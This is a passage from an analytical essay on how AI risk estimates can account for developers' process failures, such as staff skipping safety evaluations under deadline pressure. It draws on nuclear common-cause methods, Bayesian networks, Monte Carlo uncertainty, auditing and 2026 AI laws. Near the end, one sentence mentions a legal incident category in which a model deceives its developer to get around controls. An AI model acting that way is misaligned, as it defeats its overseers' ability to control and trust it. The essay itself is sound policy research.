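$$\alpha = \frac{n_2}{n_1 + n_2},$$

where $n_1$ counts the events in which one component failed and $n_2$ those in which both did. In the two-check example, staff skip at least one check in 16.4% of releases and both in 3.56%, so alpha is about 0.22. If the skips were independent, it would be 0.05. An auditor with the developer's records could calculate this without knowing anything about deadlines, then use it with the 10% skip rate to recover the 3.56% and the correct total.

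The ratio's main weakness is that it averages over all causes. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two emergency generators, one of which has failed because of bad maintenance. The plant's operators want to know how likely the other is to fail given that cause, but the usual ratio combines every cause that has ever disabled both. The ratio also normally covers only similar components in one system, whereas bad management can affect equipment throughout a plant, and a launch date can affect a developer's evaluations, request filters and review committee.

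Kelly and colleagues propose a Bayesian network with a separate variable for each cause. Once the analyst knows which causes are present, the remaining failures are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Squaring 0.449 and 0.069 separately before averaging is the same step.

Analysts can also use a network to update probabilities for a particular release. If the launch is already behind schedule, the chance that a dangerous model passes rises from 4.4% to 20%. If an auditor finds that staff skipped the first check, the chance that the release was under pressure rises from 20% to 84%, and the chance that they also skipped the second check rises from 10% to 36%.

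The NRC reasons in a similar way after a failure. Plant operators often test the backup equipment to show that a fault was isolated, but the agency gives them no credit for a successful test. In one of its examples, inadequate control of procedures has led to a wrong switch setting on one valve. Finding the right setting on a second valve doesn't show that the problem was isolated, because the same weakness could have led someone to install that valve's packing incorrectly. Likewise, if a deadline cut short a biological evaluation, an AI developer can't show that its cyber evaluation was unaffected just by showing that it ran for the planned time. The same deadline pressure may have led staff to run it on the wrong version of the model.

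With nine possible causes, a complete table of probabilities for one generator would have 512 entries. Kelly and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each cause acts separately, so they need little more than one number per cause. Their numbers are only illustrative. The nuclear industry hasn't settled on a replacement for the older ratio, and in July 2026 Wishart, Kiper and Beckton were still reviewing a way to add causes to that ratio (*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, 2026).

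Most AI risk models still leave out correlations between their parameters, which are laborious to include. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and 10 parameters have 45. Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network with small trees inside it, and represent an attacker's skill as one variable that affects several steps of an attack. But they acknowledge leaving out other likely links, such as more attackers trying when an attack is more likely to succeed.

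Releases that go well can lower the standard for later ones, and a plain Bayesian network can't represent this feedback loop. Suppose staff skip each check in 2% of cases at the first release, and the skip rate rises by two percentage points after every release without an accident. By the tenth release it is 20%. Even with no schedule pressure, the chance that a dangerous model passes has risen from 0.5% to 5.8%. A risk model fitted to the first release would leave out this twelvefold increase.

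Managers in this position would be learning from evidence that is almost uninformative. In the invented chain used earlier, one model in ten is dangerous, and attackers succeed with one in 20 of the dangerous models that are released. A developer that skipped every check would therefore have a 99.5% chance of no catastrophe after each release, and a 95% chance of getting through ten releases without one.

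An analyst can represent this by copying the network for each release, with arrows from one copy to the next, or by simulating the organisation over time, as SoTeRiA does. Both methods require estimates of how fast standards slip and how sharply they recover after a scare. No AI developer has published data to support these estimates, so at present a simulation is more useful for exploring what could happen than for estimating total risk.

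A fault tree with a common-cause event is adequate for estimating average risk over many releases, if records exist. For an AI developer about to launch one model, a small network with schedule pressure as a shared cause seems better, because the analyst can observe the deadline and change it in the calculation. The analyst should add more variables only when there is evidence for them.

### When the analyst is the one who is wrong

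Like the developer, the analyst can make mistakes, and a better model of the developer doesn't remove that possibility.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

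Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. This is a thousand times the report's estimate, so it accounts for nearly all of the total risk.

The chance that the report's argument fails may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most such errors wouldn't overturn a conclusion, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often a whole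 risk argument fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and suggests a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance of error.

The correction matters mainly when the calculated risk is tiny. In the two-check example, the calculated risk was 4.4%. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is flawed, and 10% of dangerous models pass when it is, the total is 0.99 × 0.044 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.045, or 4.5%. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument could just as easily overstate the risk as understate it, but they argue that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

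"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model and a wrong calculation. An analyst who assumed that staff skip the two checks independently, and so reported 2.1% instead of 4.4%, would have used an inadequate model. Multiplying 0.145 by itself incorrectly would be a calculation error. Neither mistake changes what the developer does, so neither is a process failure. A developer can also skip a check without making the estimate wrong, if the analyst knows about the skipped check and models it correctly.

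The two problems overlap when an estimate takes good conduct for granted. If an argument for safety has "staff ran both checks" among its premises, a skipped check makes the argument unsound. An analyst could then put process failure into the second term of the formula. In the example, staff skip at least one check in 16.4% of releases, and a dangerous model passes about 25.6% of the time when they do:

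$$0.0025 \times 0.836 + 0.256 \times 0.164 = 0.044.$$

The answer is still 4.4%, but the calculation no longer shows how much of it comes from the deadline or what would reduce it. This approach also makes double counting easy, since an analyst who applied the 16.4% again to the finished 4.4% would get 7.9%. Once the model includes process failures, the chance of a flawed argument should cover only other mistakes.

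Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument is flawed. Two analysts who both rely on the developer's account of its own testing do not provide independent arguments. If that account is false, both analysts are wrong, just as both checks failed together under the deadline.

### Carrying uncertainty through to the total

The example treats the skip rate as known to be 42%, but an outsider might put it anywhere from 10% to 80%. The usual way to carry this uncertainty through to the total is Monte Carlo simulation, which Murray and colleagues use in their cyber models. The simulation repeatedly draws values for the uncertain inputs and calculates the total each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

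How the analyst draws the values matters as much as the distributions. Suppose the skip rate under pressure is equally likely to be 10% or 74%, which averages 42%. If it is 10%, a given check misses 14.5% of the time in a pressured release, and if it is 74%, a check misses 75.3% of the time. Using one draw for both checks gives an average risk of

$$0.2 \times \frac{0.145^2 + 0.753^2}{2} + 0.0038 = 0.063,$$

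or 6.3%. A separate draw for each check would give 4.4%, as if the uncertainty weren't there. The separate draws are wrong because both checks belong to the same company. If its staff turn out to be more careless than expected, they will be more careless about both. Not knowing what sort of company it is therefore acts like another common cause, and raises the best estimate as well as widening the range.

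For a similar reason, Murray and colleagues draw all the inputs in each round of their simulation from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one step of an attack may well be pessimistic about the next, and mixing experts within a round would let their opinions cancel out. Their method still covers only the uncertainty within the model. If the model omits schedule pressure, running more rounds won't account for it, so analysts have to consider the chance of a flawed argument separately.

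Before running a simulation, an analyst can change one input at a time to see which ones matter. Raising the technical miss rate from 2.5% to 10% increases the total only from 3.9% to 5.7%, while raising the skip rate under pressure from 10% to 80% increases it from 0.8% to 13.5%. To narrow the estimate, an analyst would learn far more from the developer's records of which tests it ran than from further study of how good the tests are.

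An estimate is too uncertain to support a decision when its range includes the threshold for that decision. If a developer had promised that no more than 5% of dangerous models would pass, a range from 0.8% to 13.5% could not show whether it had kept the promise, and it would be misleading to say it had because the central figure was 4.4%. The same range would be enough to show that the developer had kept a promise of no more than 20%.

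A range too wide for that purpose may still be narrow enough to help choose between remedies. With a skip rate of 10% under pressure, halving the technical miss rate or halving the skip rates reduces the total from 0.8% to about 0.5%. With a skip rate of 80%, halving the technical miss rate reduces the total only from 13.5% to 13.1%, while halving the skip rates reduces it to 4.0%. If the two remedies cost about the same, halving the skip rates is therefore about as good or clearly better across the whole range. For AI risk in general, Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest building several imperfect models and checking whether they rank the possible measures in the same order, even when their totals disagree.

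## Who would make the estimate and what it could be used for

In the two-check example, the range of possible risks was too wide to show whether a developer had kept its promise, but good enough to choose between two remedies. How well an analyst must estimate process failures therefore depends partly on what the estimate is for. Who makes the estimate also matters, because a developer has reason to understate its own failures.

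### Lower bounds and limits

Every AI risk model leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues report a concern raised at their 2026 workshop that the scenarios chosen for modeling may cover only a fraction of the total risk. If so, many current methods give only a lower bound, and the true risk could be much higher.

Leaving out process failures lowers a risk estimate, but other assumptions may overstate the risk, such as the full access that Murray and colleagues give attackers in their cyber models. Before calling a figure a lower bound, an analyst should check that pessimistic assumptions don't outweigh the omissions.

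A lower bound on risk can show that a developer has exceeded a limit, but not that it has stayed within one. If the risk is at least 1 in 1,000, the developer has exceeded a limit of 1 in 2,000 but may or may not have met a limit of 1 in 500.

### Four uses of an estimate

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know that the risk is below some level, so it needs an upper bound. Its executives have an advantage over outsiders, because most of the steps that could have gone wrong are already in the past and they can check, for example, whether testers finished evaluating this model. If the testers skipped the evaluation, the risk in the invented chain is 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000, whatever the developer's average record. Executives still need probabilities for future steps, such as keeping the request filters running for a year after launch. A technical estimate will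 mislead them if they assume, without checking, that staff followed the plan.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) advises companies to base these decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. Companies would use risk estimates earlier, to help set those thresholds. Process failures matter more at that stage, because nobody knows yet how well staff will carry out the tests and safeguards. A company that assumed staff would carry them out perfectly could set a threshold too high and let a model become too capable before adding safeguards.

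A regulator enforcing a limit on total risk needs an upper bound too, and can't easily check what happened inside the company. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Suppose an AI regulator adopted those limits and a developer reported a technical estimate of 1 in a million. In an earlier example, a developer that skipped its evaluation also dropped its other safeguards, and the risk rose fiftyfold. The same lapse here would raise the risk to 1 in 20,000, well above the broadly acceptable level.

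The regulator could instead set a stricter limit for technical risk alone and inspect the developer's conduct separately. But to decide how much stricter the limit should be, it would need at least a rough idea of how much process failures add to the risk.

An insurer needs a best estimate of the average loss, plus a margin for uncertainty, because it loses money if it charges too little and customers if it charges too much. In the simplest insurance model, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of accidents multiplied by the average cost of each.

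Suppose two developers each release one model a year and want $1 billion of cover, and a catastrophe would use all of it. One skips the evaluation in 5% of releases and the other in 50%. With the invented chain, their yearly risks are

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.005 = 0.0012 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.003,$$

so the insurer should expect to pay out an average of $1.2 million a year for the first and $3 million for the second. An insurer that ignored process failures would expect $1 million for each. It would undercharge the careless developer badly and give neither a financial reason to finish its tests. Even a correct price wouldn't measure the danger to the public, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the policy covers.

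*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests using insurers' methods to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes that have never happened. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The United States already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

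The writers could bring process failures into the estimate by including a rushed evaluation or an unanswered warning in their accounts. But the Atlanta exercise specified the attack and estimated only its cost, and for process failures the probability is harder to estimate than the cost.

Choosing between safety measures requires the least accuracy. Jackson and colleagues think a lower bound may be adequate for this, or even an estimate of only the direction of an effect. But leaving out process failures can still lead to the wrong choice. In the two-check example, it made better tests look like the best investment. The ranking of measures would stay the same if the omission lowered every estimate by the same factor, but a model that assumes perfect conduct shows no benefit from a measure that improves conduct.

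### Why developers are poor judges of their own failures

Schuett (2023) writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who develop a model often evaluate it as well. They have strong reasons to finish quickly and may play down a worrying result without realising it. A safety framework that requires a pause when safeguards are inadequate creates a similar problem, because the expense of a pause gives the people involved good reason to find the safeguards adequate.

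Process failures are even harder for a developer to judge, because the developer has to assess its own conduct. A manager who shortened an evaluation probably had a reason that seemed good at the time, and may remember the decision as a sensible change of plan.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers have a strong incentive to avoid an honest estimate of total risk, because such an estimate would discourage investors and prompt politicians to intervene. They reviewed five developers' frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none provided for assigning probabilities to anything. One number they wanted was the chance that a developer fails to detect a dangerous capability.

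The missing numbers are consistent with that motive, but developers may also have left them out because nobody knew how to produce good ones. Collman and colleagues believe that building superintelligent AI with present knowledge would most likely end in disaster, while someone who thinks the risk is small will expect an honest estimate to be much less damaging. Collman and colleagues' case for publishing doesn't depend on who is right, since even a rough number gives critics something specific to challenge.

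Numerical limits strengthen the incentive to understate risk, and Koessler and colleagues warn that such limits may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. Understating the rate of process failure would be an easy way to do this. In the two-check example, the estimate falls from 13.5% to 0.8% if the skip rate under pressure is set at 10% instead of 80%. An outsider without the developer's records couldn't show that either rate was wrong.

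The best remedy is for the developer to supply the records and someone else to estimate the rate. At the workshop, some participants wanted outside evaluators to challenge developers' risk models with independent information. Participants also thought that an organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't later audit it. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a possible safeguard against conflicts of interest, and it would at least stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

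### Permission to break the rules

If a company publishes a 10% chance that its staff will skip a required test, people inside and outside the company may start to treat skipping it as normal, although predicting misconduct doesn't usually excuse it. Police forces forecast burglaries, and Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of mistakes by reactor operators, without approving of either.

The objection is stronger when the prediction counts towards a limit. Suppose a regulator allows a risk of 1 in 500, and the technical estimate is 1 in 1,000. In the invented chain, a developer that skips a quarter of its evaluations has a risk of exactly 1 in 500, so it could claim that the skipped evaluations were within its allowance.

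Reporting the risk both with and without process failures would show how much the developer's conduct adds to it. For example, the developer might have to report that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if staff run every evaluation and 1 in 500 at the rate they actually run them, which would mean that its conduct doubles the risk. A regulator could limit the difference as well as the total. The developer would prefer to quote only the smaller number, so the regulator would have to require it to report both together.

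The duty to run each test should also still apply however high or low the estimate is. This is consistent with Koessler and colleagues' advice to treat a risk threshold as one consideration among several rather than a strict rule.

It is hard to stop developers from gaming the measures used in an estimate. If a regulator tracks the share of planned tests that staff complete, a developer can plan fewer tests. If it counts reported failures, managers can discourage staff from reporting them. If it measures the time between the end of training and the launch, the developer can declare training finished a week before it is. Giving all developers the same list of tests would address the first problem. The other two would be more likely to be caught if auditors chose releases at random and read the original logs.

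How much people cheat will also depend on how the estimate is used. A safety team choosing between two remedies gains little from a false figure, but a company gains a great deal from one if it can launch only when its estimate is below a limit. An indicator that works well inside a company may therefore become unreliable once a regulator bases decisions on it.

### Who could obtain the records

An internal audit team is the obvious candidate to make the estimate. Schuett recommends that the team be independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors, whose part-time members otherwise depend on what executives tell them. The auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in substance or only as a formality. They could also collect figures that analysts lack by counting the planned and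 completed tests in every release and logging warnings, including those that led to nothing.

Schuett acknowledges that senior managers may gain control of the auditors, that audits slow work down, and that their value depends on how good the auditors are at spotting problems. The board would also receive the findings in private, so the public might never see them.

External auditors are more independent, but they need access, and the company they examine usually pays them. Embedded evaluators, such as the Apollo team that is due to spend four months inside OpenAI, may notice things that nobody writes down, like a test that staff quietly abandoned. But they see few releases. If Apollo watched three launches and saw no process failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

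Workshop participants also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of mistakes and close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. According to Jackson and colleagues, it began because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so people in aviation have less to fear from reporting to it. A similar body for AI could collect reports from several developers about skipped tests and ignored warnings, including the many cases that harmed nobody.

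Participants also wanted safe-harbour rules to protect people and companies that disclose a danger in good faith, but the scope of that protection would be difficult to settle. If a developer could escape punishment for any failure it reported, it would have less reason to follow the rules. If the protection covered only honest mistakes, a manager who had deliberately shortened a test would have no reason to come forward, although a colleague still might.

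Confidential reports alone wouldn't give a failure rate, but an analyst could compare them with an auditor's list, as in the earlier example with two auditors. The reports would need enough detail for the analyst to match them to entries on the list, but removing such detail is one way to protect the people who write them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the four main legal instruments on catastrophic AI risk requires a developer to quantify its process failures.

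| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Risk assessment | Incident reports | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to developers that have signed it | Risk modelling and estimation by "state of the art" methods | Yes, under the EU AI Act | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published framework with the developer's own thresholds | Normally within 15 days | No |
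| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published framework for severe harms | Yes | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, from 2028 | Within 72 hours | Yes, from 2028 |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a calculation, because its signatories must model and estimate the risks. But it doesn't define "state of the art", and Jackson and colleagues say experts haven't agreed on what the phrase means. A developer can therefore follow the Code without estimating how often its own staff skip a test.

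New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date it takes effect. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act, California's law and parts of the EU's AI Act as rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks.

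SB 53 is the law that OpenAI allegedly broke by leaving out risk ratings. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These thresholds apply to the size of the harm, not its probability.

Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must follow their published frameworks and explain any material change within 30 days. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law penalizes a process failure regardless of how much risk it adds. The penalty may give developers a reason not to keep the records an analyst would need.

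The yearly incident totals that California must publish from January 2027 will leave out most process failures. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident in state law requires injury, death or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A skipped evaluation that hurts nobody meets neither part of the definition, so the totals won't include it.

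The law's protections for employees are more useful here. Large developers must give staff who manage these risks an anonymous way to report violations, including breaches of the framework. Directors and officers must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law will require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

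The following audit details come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

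These reports could become the first regular public record of process failures at AI developers, but the record would have gaps. Auditors could leave out failures they considered immaterial. If a developer had deleted a test from its framework, not running that test wouldn't count as a deviation. Readers also couldn't calculate a failure rate from a list of deviations unless the report included the number of steps the auditor checked. The auditor should have access to the records needed to count those steps, so a regulator that wanted a failure rate could ask how many tests the developer planned and how many it completed, without asking anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
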